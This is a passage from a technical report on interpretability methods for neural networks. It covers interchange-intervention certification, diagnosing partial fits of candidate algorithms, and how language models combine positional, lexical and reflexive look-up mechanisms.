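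| (2, 3, 7) | 9 | M^XY |

The three interventions have a total cost of 3. A single source that changes all three numbers by different amounts, such as (3, 5, 8), also has a cost of 3 and separates all seven candidates at once, but it exceeds the limit. The sequence with the lowest total cost can therefore differ from the shortest one.

If the true system is among the initial candidates, ISS never discards it, because it always predicts its own results correctly. When ISS stops, all the remaining candidates predict the same result as the true system for every permitted intervention within the cost limit. Each intervention removes at least one candidate, so K candidates require at most K − 1 interventions.

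Khanzadeh and colleagues also prove lower bounds that apply to every method. When some intervention within the limit can distinguish a rival from the truth, a method that never runs such an intervention gets the same results whichever of the two is true. It therefore issues the same certificate, which must be wrong in one of the cases. To avoid this, the method must use at least the resources needed to rule out the rival that takes the most resources to distinguish. With yes-or-no answers and C groups of distinguishable candidates, the worst case also requires at least $\lceil \log_2 C \rceil$ interventions, as in the counting argument above.

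Sometimes a researcher has to choose all the interventions in advance, for example to run them in one large batch. Every pair of distinguishable candidates then needs at least one intervention that separates it. A greedy method repeatedly adds the intervention that separates the most new pairs per unit of cost. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that its total cost is at most

$$1 + \ln\binom{K}{2}$$

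times the lowest possible cost of such a plan. For 64 candidates this factor is about 8.6. It is a worst-case limit, and the greedy plan is often much closer to the best one.

Finding a separating intervention can be hard. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that deciding whether two candidates differ on any intervention within a given cost is NP-complete, even when each variable has at most two direct causes. One version of their proof compares a candidate that evaluates a logical formula with one that always outputs "false". If the researcher can change only the inputs, the two differ exactly when some setting of the inputs makes the formula true, and no known method can find such a setting quickly for every large formula.

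This difficulty doesn't arise in the addition task, because a computer can check all 1,000 sources for a base. It could matter for a language model, where there are too many possible source texts to list. Limiting how many variables an intervention may change also makes the search manageable.

ISS as described depends on reliable results. If the right candidate fails on 10 percent of interventions, and candidates are discarded after one failure, it has a 73 percent chance of remaining after three rounds. A researcher could use five sources in each round that separate the candidates in the same way, and go with the majority result. If the failures are independent, each majority is right about 99 percent of the time, which raises the chance of remaining after three rounds to 97 percent.

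### Testing the procedure on coloured digits

Khanzadeh and colleagues tested ISS on networks that process the images of three coloured digits described earlier. The left digit acts as a pointer. If it is below 5, the network should use the middle digit, and otherwise the right one. The correct answer is "yes" if the chosen digit is at least 5. In the ordinary images, digits of 5 or more are close to red and smaller digits are close to green.

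Each candidate describes how the network's internal reading of a digit depends on its shape and colour, and how the pointer selects one of these readings. Colour varies continuously, so there are infinitely many candidates. The researchers used an exact optimisation method to check whether any two remaining candidates could differ by more than 0.05 in the probability of "yes".

They examined 18 networks, with 10 images for each:

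- Nine learned the task from images in which each digit's colour came from the range for its size either always, 90 percent of the time or half the time, and was random otherwise.
- Six had a known mix of shape and colour built into their readings through training.
- Three had a bypass, so that the pointer's official reading had no effect on the output.

An intervention could either change a digit's colour, at a cost equal to the change on a scale from 0 (green) to 1 (red), or replace the digit with one from the other size group, at a cost of 1. With a cost limit of 0.5 and no bypass, ISS needed an average of 13.6 of the roughly 212 permitted interventions per image. The table compares the total cost of ISS with that of two alternatives.

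| Method | Average total cost |
|---|---|
| ISS | 4.0 |
| Random choice among interventions on which candidates disagree | 5.3 |
| Random choice among all permitted interventions | 33.9 |

Most of the saving comes from avoiding interventions on which the candidates agree. Choosing the cheapest of the useful ones adds a smaller gain.

Raising the cost limit to 1 increased the average to 37.6 interventions, because the certificate then covered about 757 possible interventions. At the lower limit, networks trained on images with perfectly matching colours needed 7.6 interventions, compared with 21.1 for those trained on images where half the colours were random. The second group relied on shape, and their readings varied with the handwriting, so the ordinary images provided less information about these networks.

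The true description was among the candidates for 96 percent of the images from networks without a bypass. For these images, the researchers checked the certificates from 1,728 runs against every permitted intervention and found no errors. For the remaining images, 12 percent of the certificates were wrong.

A simpler version of the experiment used only pure red and pure green, which reduced the list to 64 candidates. ISS never needed more than six image edits (exactly $\log_2 64$) to certify all combinations of up to two changes. The number of edits grew slowly with the number of candidates. In a larger version, two pointer digits together selected one of four other digits, which gave 4,096 candidates. ISS needed about 12 edits to cover up to three changes.

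These networks were unusually easy to examine because each digit's reading was a single number in a known place. In most networks, a researcher would first have to learn an alignment, and these counts don't include that work.

### When no candidate is right

In the three bypass networks, a separate part of the network selected which digit to use. Under every candidate, changing the official reading could change that selection.

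Interventions on the image alone didn't expose the problem. Both readings of the pointer depended on its colour, so the candidates could still describe how the network responded to edited images, and all the certificates were correct. When the researchers also allowed interventions on the pointer's internal reading, some runs ended in a void certificate, meaning one that gave a wrong prediction for some permitted intervention. This happened in 37 percent of runs at a cost limit of 0.5 and 97 percent at a limit of 1.

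ISS can miss such errors because it runs only interventions on which the candidates disagree. All the candidates agreed that the pointer's reading mattered, so ISS did not choose interventions to test that assumption. In the simpler version with two colours, ISS sometimes changed the pointer's reading to learn about the digit the pointer was supposed to select. The network ignored the change, so the output stayed the same, which led to a false conclusion about the other digit.

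This can easily happen in the addition task. Suppose the patch has no effect, so the network always outputs 9 for the base (2, 3, 4). The source (5, 3, 4) eliminates every candidate whose P includes X, and (2, 6, 4) eliminates every remaining candidate whose P includes Y. Only M^Z is left, so ISS stops after two interventions with a void certificate. The source (2, 3, 7) would have revealed the error, since M^Z predicts 12, but ISS doesn't try it because no remaining candidate makes a different prediction.

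A source such as (3, 5, 8) would have avoided the problem. The seven candidates predict the seven sums from 10 to 16, so an output of 9 refutes all of them. With yes-or-no answers, a result can refute every candidate only when they all make the same prediction, and ISS doesn't run the intervention in that case.

The remedy is the random checks mentioned earlier, which include interventions on which the remaining candidates agree. Twenty of them refuted 69 percent of the void certificates at the wider limit. Suppose the remaining candidates are wrong on a share ρ of the permitted interventions. The chance that N random checks all miss the error is $(1-\rho)^N$, which is at most $e^{-\rho N}$. To keep the chance of missing it at or below β, it is therefore enough to run

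$$N \ge \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{\rho}$$

checks. If the candidates are wrong on 5 percent of interventions, 60 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. If they are wrong on 1 percent, the number rises to 300. Twenty checks would catch an error rate of 5 percent only about 64 percent of the time.

For a mixture, these checks need random base inputs as well as random sources. If the network uses an unlisted algorithm on 10 of the 1,000 addition inputs, 300 checks on a single base will probably miss it, because that base is unlikely to be one of the ten. With 300 random bases, the chance of including at least one of the ten is about 95 percent. To detect the unlisted algorithm, the researcher also needs to pair such a base with a source on which that algorithm and the assigned candidate give different answers.

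## Is an apparent mixture one algorithm with a missing variable?

A candidate algorithm may work on some inputs and fail on others even though the network runs one algorithm on every input. This can happen when the candidate merges two of the network's quantities into a single variable. Interchanges then succeed while the overlooked quantity stays the same and can fail when it changes, so a search for cells finds a division that looks like a mixture.

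Xia and Bareinboim's *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* studies variables like this in general. A variable is too coarse when two changes to the detailed system have different effects but count as the same change to the variable. In an interchange experiment, two sources would then give P the same value but produce different outputs when patched into the same base.

### Diagnosing a partial fit in four steps

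When a candidate algorithm has a middling interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), Li and colleagues search for what it leaves out. They first discard every input that the network answers incorrectly, so that a failed interchange reflects a problem with the hypothesis and not an ordinary mistake by the network. But if one of the network's algorithms is a shortcut that sometimes gives wrong answers, this filter removes the inputs that would best reveal it.

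The second step is to find an alignment, either with distributed alignment search (DAS) or by copying a whole hidden state. An IIA near 1 suggests the hypothesis may already be adequate, and an IIA near chance suggests the alignment is uninformative. If the IIA is in between, the third step is to search the graph, as described earlier, for groups in which at least 98 percent of pairs work in both directions. This search uses the same candidate throughout, unlike the greedy partition of Pîslar and colleagues, so finding two groups doesn't by itself imply two algorithms.

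Finally, a classifier learns to predict an input's group. Its features can be properties that a person has labelled, or the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. If the classifier predicts accurately on new inputs, the groups are probably not due to chance in the sample.

### The logic task

Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on sequences of six symbols. Three comparisons determine the answer:

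- A is true if the third and fifth symbols differ.
- B is true if the first and sixth differ.
- C is true if the second and fourth match.

The correct answer is "(A and B) or C". Each comparison is true about half the time, and the network reached 99.7 percent accuracy.

The experiment started with a deliberately poor hypothesis, whose only variable is the answer. This trivial model can still fail because the patch swaps only one coordinate of the hidden state at one token. DAS found a nearly perfect alignment at the end of the prompt, where the network has its answer ready. The alignment mentioned earlier, with an IIA of about 0.78, is at an earlier token in layer 7. "A and B" is false in one of its two groups and true in the other.

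The division makes sense if the earlier location holds only C. Write D for "A and B". A patch then replaces C and leaves D alone, so the network outputs "D from the base, or C from the source". The candidate predicts the source's whole answer, "D from the source, or C from the source". The two always agree when D is the same in base and source. When it differs, there are four cases:

| D in base | D in source | C in source | Network's output | Candidate's prediction |
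|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | true | false | false | true |
| false | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true | false |
| true | false | true | true | true |

The first two rows show why the variable is too coarse. Both sources have the answer "true", so the candidate treats them as the same intervention, but they have different effects on the same base.

This account also predicts the score. The following is an original calculation, not a result from the paper. D is true for a quarter of inputs. If C is true in the source, which happens half the time, the network and the candidate always agree. Otherwise, they agree only when D matches, so the expected accuracy is

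$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{16} + \frac{9}{16}\right) \approx 0.81$$

The measured 0.78 is close to this. A patch with no effect would score about 0.53.

The group where D is false provides better evidence than the group where D is true. When D is false, the answer equals C, so swapping C can change the answer, and successful interchanges show that the location carries C. When D is true, the answer is "true" whatever C is, so every interchange within that group succeeds even if the patch does nothing. The 2021 rule would reject the group where D is true, because it requires at least one pair for which the candidate predicts a change.

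### Adding the variable

Someone who saw only the groups might describe the network as a mixture that reports C on some inputs and always says "true" on the others. With D as a variable, both parts become one rule:

$$O = \begin{cases} C & \text{if } D \text{ is false} \\ \text{true} & \text{if } D \text{ is true} \end{cases} \qquad\Longleftrightarrow\qquad O = D \text{ or } C$$

Any mixture can be rewritten as one algorithm with a switch, so the rewriting alone proves little. The stronger evidence is that the network stores the switch. DAS found a nearly perfect alignment for D at a later token, also in layer 7. On random pairs, a patch with no effect would score 0.81 for this variable, because changing D alters the answer only if C is false in the base. A nearly perfect score therefore requires the patch to succeed on most of the pairs where D should matter. In every pair where D should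 matter, the base and the source come from different groups.

Locating D also helps rule out another algorithm. The formula "(A or C) and (B or C)" gives the same answer as "(A and B) or C" on every input, so no test of the network's answers can distinguish them. Swapping C has the same effect in both, so it can't distinguish them either. But suppose the base has A and B true and C false, while the source has A and B false and C true. Swapping D changes the answer from true to false. In the other formula, "A or C" and "B or C" are true in both base and source, so swapping either or both leaves the answer true. Li and colleagues conclude that the network computes "A and B" first.

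They then repeated the procedure on D. At an earlier location, in layer 5, the alignment for D was better than the baseline but imperfect, and the search again found two groups. A was always false in the first group, so they split D into A and B. A separate alignment search placed A at the layer 5 location and C at the location from the first round.

This second division is harder to interpret. If the layer 5 location holds only A, interchanges succeed between any two inputs where A is false, which is half of all inputs. They also succeed between any two inputs with the same B. Inputs where A is false and C is true can be interchanged successfully with every other input, so adding them to a group with the same B gives a group containing five eighths of all inputs. A different search could therefore have found a group based on B, even though the location holds A. The groups show that D combines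 several quantities, but the researcher still needs a separate alignment search to find where each one is stored.

### Groups that follow single languages

A division can also come from a bad alignment. Li and colleagues test factual recall on *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of facts such as a city's country, continent and language. Patching the part of the hidden state that represents language should change the language the model names for a city, but not the continent. The benchmark's Cause score measures whether the language changes as intended, and its Iso score measures whether the continent stays the same. Multi-task DAS (MDAS) trains an alignment for both goals.

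Li and colleagues used MDAS to look for language at layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, on the last token of the city's name. The resulting alignment, mentioned earlier, had an IIA of 14.3 percent on held-out data but about 98 percent within its English and Spanish groups. When they allowed fewer groups, the English-speaking cities separated first and the Spanish-speaking ones next. All other cities fell into a remainder with very low accuracy.

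The candidate algorithm is the same for the English and Spanish groups: retrieve the city's language and report it. Only the value of the language variable differs. Li and colleagues attribute the result to the two training goals rather than to separate algorithms for English and Spanish. In their view, MDAS kept language separate from the other facts only by discarding much of the information about language, which they describe as a collapse of the representation.

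Earlier results make this plausible. Huang and colleagues found that all five supervised methods they tried had difficulty separating country from language in Llama-2-7B, although language and continent could be separated. If a subspace can't carry language without also carrying country, one way to leave country unchanged is to use a subspace that carries less of both.

But the results give little evidence that the alignment carries language. If it distinguished English from Spanish, patching a Madrid prompt with a London source would make the model answer "English", and the reverse patch would make it answer "Spanish". An edge would then join the two cities in the graph, and their groups would tend to merge. Instead, Li and colleagues report that interchanges between languages failed.

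A patch with no effect could produce similar results. If, hypothetically, 30 percent of the cities were English-speaking, 20 percent were Spanish-speaking, and the rest had many different languages, such a patch would score at least 0.3² + 0.2², or 13 percent. The real patch may have had some effect, because only about 10 percent of pairs worked in both directions. If that figure and the 14.3 percent describe similar pairs, some interchanges worked in only one direction, which can't happen with a patch that does nothing.

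Other methods have found more. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, reports that DAS reaches 70 percent accuracy for the language variable at the best layer of Llama-3.1. Half of the interventions should leave the answer unchanged, so a patch with no effect would score about 50 percent.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, trained a second network to choose which tokens to patch for each pair of inputs. Their results for Llama3-8B average over several facts about cities:

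| Method | Intended fact changed (Cause) | Other facts unchanged (Iso) |
|---|---|---|
| MDAS, fixed token | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| HyperDAS, chosen tokens | 70.8% | 93.9% |

The 14.3 percent therefore reflects one alignment more than it reflects how Llama represents language. The gain from choosing tokens is also consistent with another explanation for partial success, which Geiger and colleagues raised for BERT in 2020. They suggested that the network may store a variable in different places for different inputs. However, HyperDAS has more freedom than MDAS, and Sun and colleagues warn that such a powerful method could add information to the model instead of finding what is there.

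### From a group to an explanation

In the logic task, the researchers knew the formula, so they could label every input with the truth values of A, B and C and see what separated the groups. For most tasks, researchers would have to work this out from lists of inputs. In the 2020 study of BERT, the largest group used only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific words (such as "pugs" in "pugs are dogs"). This showed that the group was not a random sample, but it did not show which variable was missing.

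A classifier can help with the search, but the properties it finds may only correlate with group membership rather than cause it. For the cities, a classifier using sparse-autoencoder features predicted the group with 90 percent accuracy, yet its most important features were only loosely related to the languages. Accuracy should also be compared with a baseline. In the logic task, always guessing the larger group would be right about 75 percent of the time. A stronger test is to change the property and see whether the input changes group. For example, if A is true and B is false, changing the sixth symbol can make B true without affecting A or C. The input should then behave like those in the other group.

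Inputs can also be grouped together by coincidence. *Input swap graphs*, a forum post from the AI company Conjecture, gives the example of a program that adds two numbers and outputs only whether the sum is odd or even. If the component that stores the sum holds 4 on one input and 10 on another, swapping these values doesn't change the output. The post groups inputs when a swap leaves the output unchanged. Li and colleagues use a different rule, but a yes-or-no answer hides differences under both. The post recommends recording the probabilities of all possible outputs, which makes such coincidences less likely.

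The method also needs a task and a candidate algorithm to start from. Causal tests typically require a full specification of the algorithm in advance, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) observes. Li and colleagues' method can improve a hypothesis, but a person still has to choose the first one and decide what to add.

Most of the hypotheses tested had a single variable, and hypotheses with more variables would be harder to test this way. The graph joins two inputs only if the interchange works in both directions for every variable, so three variables require six successful interchanges. If each succeeds 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, only about 74 percent of the pairs (0.95⁶) are joined. A correct algorithm with slightly noisy alignments could therefore fail to produce a large group at the 98 percent threshold.

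### Testing the variable between groups

To distinguish a missing variable from a mixture, a researcher can add the proposed variable, find its location using one set of inputs, and run interchanges between the groups on another set. In the logic task, C and D have separate locations at different tokens in the same layer, so a researcher can swap either one or both without one patch disturbing the other. The revised algorithm makes a prediction for each case:

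| Base | Source | Swap C only | Swap D only | Swap both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D false, C false | D true, C false | false | true | true |
| D true, C false | D false, C true | true | false | true |

If these predictions hold for most pairs from different groups, one algorithm explains both groups, and the division is no longer evidence of a mixture. Li and colleagues align C and D separately, which covers the columns with a single swap, but they don't report the joint test, which swaps both. The joint test matters because two alignments can work separately but interfere with each other when combined.

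The test should also check intermediate values directly instead of relying on the final answer. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) notes that even a perfect IIA doesn't establish a causal abstraction, because the intermediate variables may still be inconsistent. If the network computes D from A, swapping A in layer 5 should change the value stored at D's location in layer 7 whenever B is true in the base and A differs between base and source.

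In a real mixture, some interchanges between groups should keep failing even after the researcher adds the variable, because the network computes or stores something different in each group. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) describes a possible case. Its tasks have two steps, such as finding the company that makes a product and then that company's CEO. The intermediate answer shows up clearly in the model's hidden states on some inputs but barely appears on others. The researchers patched in a hidden state from a run with a different starting item and a different second step. The patch had clearly different effects on the two sets of inputs, which suggests that the model sometimes skips the intermediate step.

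Even this pattern could have another explanation. The researchers chose the patch location using inputs where the intermediate answer was easy to read, so the model might store it elsewhere on other inputs. A bad alignment or the wrong choice of variable would also make patches between groups fail, so continued failure is weaker evidence for a mixture than success is for a missing variable.

A successful result also needs a control, because an extra variable with its own alignment makes the hypothesis more flexible. The researcher can randomly divide the inputs into groups of the same sizes as the original ones, fit an alignment for the random label in the same way, and compare the two alignments' success rates on the same kinds of pairs.

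## Does a network switch between algorithms or run several at once?

Much of the evidence on this question comes from a simple task, looking up an item in a list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave language models a list of who loves what, then asked about one of the people. Earlier studies had concluded, mainly from very short lists, that a model finds the answer by its position in the list. When the list had 20 groups of words, position explained only some of the answers.

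### Three ways to look up a word

Suppose the fourth pair in the list is Tim and tea, and the question is "What does Tim love?" A positional mechanism stores "fourth" and retrieves the food in the fourth pair. A lexical mechanism stores "Tim" and retrieves the food paired with that name. A reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to the answer, "tea", and follows it to where "tea" appears in the list.

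All three mechanisms lead to the same answer in an ordinary run, so the researchers designed source inputs that separate them. In their example, the base and source lists contain the same words in different arrangements:

| Place in the list | Base | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

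The answer is "tea" for the base and "pie" for the source. The researchers ran the base and replaced the hidden state at the last token of the prompt with the one from the source, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer. This is a shared-site test, so the patched model's answer shows which mechanism prevailed:

| Mechanism | What the patch brings from the source | Answer on the base |
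|---|---|---|
| Positional | "second in the list" | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None | nothing that affects the answer | tea |

The reflexive mechanism makes sense when the answer comes before the word that the question mentions, though it seems roundabout because the model has to locate the answer before retrieving it. In "Tim loves tea", the model processes "Tim" before it reaches "tea", so when asked "Who loves tea?" it can't search for a name labelled "tea". But the hidden state for "tea" can hold a pointer back to "Tim", which the model can pick up when "tea" appears again in the question.

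Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this account by blocking attention, the operation that passes information from one word to another. When the answer came first in its pair, accuracy fell to 6 percent after they blocked the key word in the question from receiving information from the matching part of the list. When the answer came last, accuracy stayed at 90 percent even after they blocked the key word from receiving information from any item in the list.

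### Which mechanism prevails

The researchers tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks, and tested two of those models on all ten tasks, which included objects in boxes and musicians at a festival. The pattern was similar throughout. When the source question was about a group near the start or end of the list, the patched model mostly gave the positional answer. For groups in the middle, the positional mechanism accounted for only about 20 percent of answers.

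Most of the other answers in the middle matched the lexical or reflexive prediction. The lexical mechanism dominated when the answer was the last word in its group, and the reflexive mechanism dominated when it was the first. When it was the middle word of three, both contributed. Some answers matched none of the predictions, but these usually came from groups close to the one the positional mechanism predicted. The model seemed to locate the position only roughly, missing by a place or two.

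Position was less reliable in the middle of longer lists. When the researchers padded shorter lists with irrelevant sentences to the length of the full list of 20 groups, it made little difference, so the number of groups matters more than the length of the text. But with much more padding, about 10,000 tokens, the lexical mechanism lost influence, and positional information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

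### A pointer or the answer itself

When the patched model answers "pie" in the example, the patch may have carried either a pointer to "pie" or the source's answer itself. To distinguish these, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source's answer to a word that doesn't occur in the base, such as "cod". A patch that carries the answer should make the model say "cod", whereas a pointer to "cod" would have nothing in the base to refer to.

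The patched model didn't output "cod". This could also happen if models tend not to output words that are missing from the text, so the researchers repeated the patch one layer later, after the model had retrieved its answer. This time the model did output "cod", so the earlier hidden state held a pointer and the later one held the answer.

When the model could not use the pointer, its answers clustered around the positional prediction. This suggests that the patched state already contained positional information, even where another mechanism usually determined the answer.

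### An additive formula

To describe how the mechanisms combine, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built on the combined model of Pîslar and colleagues, but let every mechanism contribute on every input. Let $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ be the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to after the patch. In the example, these are groups 2, 1 and 3. The score of the candidate answer in group i is

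$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

The positional term is a bell curve centred on group $i_P$, so neighbouring groups also gain some score. Its width varies with the position in a list of n groups:

$$\sigma(i_P) = \alpha\left(\frac{i_P}{n}\right)^2 + \beta\,\frac{i_P}{n} + \gamma$$

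If σ is 0.5, the next group gets only 14 percent as much positional signal as the group at the centre. If σ is 3, it gets 95 percent, and the model can easily confuse the two groups. A wider curve is also lower, so the signal becomes weaker as well as less precise.

The lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of a single word. The bracket $\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\}$ is 1 for the group the lexical mechanism points to and 0 for the others, and the reflexive bracket works the same way. Both mechanisms have a separate weight for each place in the list, so the balance between mechanisms can change from one input to another. For 20 groups, the formula has 44 adjustable numbers: 20 lexical weights, 20 reflexive weights, one positional weight, and α, β and γ.

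The researchers fitted these numbers to the averaged answer probabilities from the 8,000 settings described earlier. They used 70 percent of the settings for training and divided the rest between validation and testing. They measured the fit by Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 when two probability distributions are identical and 0 when they have no answer in common. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B on the music task.

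| Version of the formula | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Positional bell curve only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
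| Every group equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula scores 0.95 on average, compared with 0.44 for exact position and 0.50 for a uniform guess. This comparison overstates the benefit of mixing mechanisms, because exact position puts all the probability on one group and gets no credit for a near miss. Allowing for near misses raises the average for position alone to 0.76, and adding the lexical and reflexive terms raises it to 0.95.

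The formula did almost as well on a second task and on Qwen2.5-7B, with scores between 0.92 and 0.95. It treats the mechanisms as independent, but their measured effects depended on each other. When the lexical and positional mechanisms pointed to nearby groups, the lexical effect grew and the positional effect shrank. When the lexical and reflexive mechanisms pointed to nearby groups, the lexical effect shrank.

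### What an average hides

Each of the 8,000 distributions is an average over 150 interventions, so a good fit to them doesn't show that the network adds the mechanisms together on any single input. If half the inputs give answer A and the other half give answer B, the average is the same as if the network were evenly split between A and B on every input.

The scores below are invented to illustrate this, and the comparison is this report's own analysis. Mechanism 1 supports A, mechanism 2 supports B, and all other words score 0.

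| Network | Inputs | Score of A | Score of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches between mechanisms | Half | 15 | 0 | 100% |
| | Other half | 0 | 15 | 0% |
| Adds them with varying weights | Half | 15 | 10 | 99% |
| | Other half | 10 | 15 | 1% |
| Adds them with equal weights | All | 12 | 12 | 50% |

All three networks give each answer an average probability of 50 percent, so the formula fits them equally well. In the first two, however, it would predict the answer to an individual input no better than a coin toss. A similarity of 0.95 therefore doesn't mean the formula predicts 95 percent of answers.

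The averages do rule out a switch that depends only on which places in the list the three mechanisms point to. Those places stay the same within each setting, so such a switch would select the same mechanism in all 150 interventions, and the average would show that one mechanism determines the answer. Averaging can hide only a switch that depends on something else, such as the particular names and foods.

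Counting which mechanism prevails on each input also can't show whether a network switches between mechanisms or combines them. Enouen and Galhotra (2026) made these counts for 22 models and 29 tasks, with 1,000 samples per task. Among the answers that matched one of the three mechanisms, the positional share ranged from 22 percent in Gemma-4 2B to 65 percent in Qwen2.5 72B. Their paper, *Shifting Mechanisms*, notes that a model may use different mechanisms on different samples. But a network that adds the mechanisms with varying weights gives the same counts as one that switches, because each answer shows only which candidate scored highest.

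The score of the losing answer on each input can show whether a network switches between mechanisms or adds their contributions. If it switches, the answer favoured by the unused mechanism should score no higher than words that no mechanism supports, but if it adds, that answer should score clearly higher, like the 10 in the table. Gur-Arieh and colleagues collected the scores for individual interventions before averaging them, so this comparison needs no new kind of experiment.

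Another of their experiments favours adding. They arranged inputs so that the positional mechanism pointed to the same word as the lexical or reflexive one, and Gemma-2-2B consistently chose that word. If the network had used only position on some of these inputs, near misses should still have occurred in the middle of the list. Their absence suggests that the other mechanism contributed on those inputs too. A switch could explain the result only if it never selected the positional mechanism alone when the mechanisms agreed.

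### Contributions on a single input

On other tasks, researchers have measured what individual parts of a network contribute to a single answer. In a transformer, each part adds its output to a running total, and the model calculates each word's final score from that total, so researchers can estimate how much each part raises or lowers a particular word's score.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, used this approach to study how Pythia-2.8B recalls facts. Given "The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads respond to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of words such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others respond to "country" and raise the scores of many country names. Both groups raise the score of "Italy", which becomes the model's top prediction.

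Some heads contribute even when their information is irrelevant. When the prompt asked for Michael Jordan's country, one head still raised the score for "basketball". A network that switched off unused mechanisms wouldn't do this. Chughtai and colleagues illustrate how separate contributions can add up with a network that checks whether a number is divisible by 6. It adds 1 to the score for "true" if the number is divisible by 2 and another 1 if it is divisible by 3, while "false" always scores 1.5. So "true" loses for 4, where it scores 1, but wins for 6, where it scores 2. Neither check is enough by itself, whereas in the list task each mechanism points to the right answer in an ordinary run.

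Contributions can also work against each other. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied how seven language models close brackets in computer code. GPT-2 XL always failed when it needed three or four closing brackets, but amplifying the ten attention heads that most reliably favoured the right answer raised its accuracy to about 100 percent. The useful contributions were already present on the inputs the model got wrong, but less reliable parts outweighed them. In CodeLlama-7B, one head favoured the right answer almost every time, while the full model was right 96 percent of the time.

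The bracket study also shows why it can be hard to single out one mechanism. In Pythia-6.9B, amplifying either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads raised accuracy to about 100 percent. Rai and colleagues caution that their method assumes contributions simply add up and may miss parts that suppress others.

When Llama3-8B does arithmetic, it both switches between mechanisms and runs several at once. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that the model relies on many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and others respond to different features of the numbers. Each slightly raises the model's score for the correct answer, 158. The input determines which neurons respond, and the network adds up their effects.

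Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to patterns of this kind. When they disabled all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on the relevant problems fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent. The model still solved most of these problems because other neurons supported the right answer. If each problem depended on a single pattern, disabling its neurons should have reduced accuracy much more.

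### Groups found automatically

In the list task, Li and colleagues looked for a way to divide the inputs without specifying the division in advance. They tested only the positional mechanism, using Gemma-2-2B and lists of 10 groups, and tried interchanges between all pairs of 512 prompts. Interchanges worked in both directions for 24 percent of the pairs. Using the search described earlier, they then found a set of inputs on which the positional mechanism worked well. In most of these, the question was about one of the first three places in the list or the last one.

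The researchers trained two classifiers to predict which new inputs belonged in this group. The inputs selected using only the list position had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 90 percent, and those selected using internal features from a sparse autoencoder had 98 percent. A patch with no effect can't explain these scores, because it would pass only when both inputs contained a question about the same position, which is about a quarter of pairs if the four positions are equally common.

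The gap between 90 and 98 percent suggests that list position isn't the only factor. The positional mechanism may work better for one question than for another about the same place in the list, and this difference may be detectable from the hidden state. Averaging within a setting would hide such variation. But a classifier can also improve its score by selecting a smaller, easier group, so a fair comparison should use groups of equal size.

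The internal features may also reflect only how clearly the model represents the position. Li and colleagues used them to predict which inputs belonged in the group but didn't test whether changing a feature changes the mechanism.

### Testing for a switch

Position could lose influence in the middle of the list even if the network never switches between mechanisms. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that hidden states for the first and last groups are easy to tell apart, while those for the middle groups overlap. If the positional signal is weak there, the other two mechanisms can outweigh it when the signals are added.

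Enouen and Galhotra provide some support for this explanation, finding that a model with a less distinct positional signal also used position less. They compared a small model in which every layer received information about word order with one in which only layers limited to a short window of text did. A probe could read an item's place in the list with 94.8 percent accuracy in the first model and 82.7 percent in the second. The share of positional answers fell from 17.6 percent in the first to 10.0 percent in the second, while the lexical share rose from 56.6 to 68.6 percent.

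A true switch would change which mechanism controls the answer without changing the information available to each mechanism. To test for one, a researcher could start with a patch that produces the positional answer, such as "jam" in the earlier example, then repeat the patch while setting the suspected switch to its usual value for questions about the middle of a long list. If it is a switch, the answer should change to "ale" or "pie". The reverse change, on a question about the middle of the list, should make the answers cluster around the positional prediction.

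This test needs several controls. If the researcher changes the suspected switch in an ordinary run, the answer should stay the same, because all three mechanisms agree. A different answer would mean the change had disrupted retrieval or favoured a particular word. The position should also remain as easy to read as before, since erasing it would weaken the positional mechanism without involving a switch. Changes of the same size in random directions should have much less effect.

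The studies of list look-up don't include such a test, but Minder, Du and colleagues ran a similar one on another task in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024). Their prompts contain a false statement, such as that Paris is in England, and then ask where Paris is. An instruction tells the model either to rely on the statement or to ignore it. After further training, versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral and Gemma-2 followed these instructions with 85 to 95 percent accuracy.

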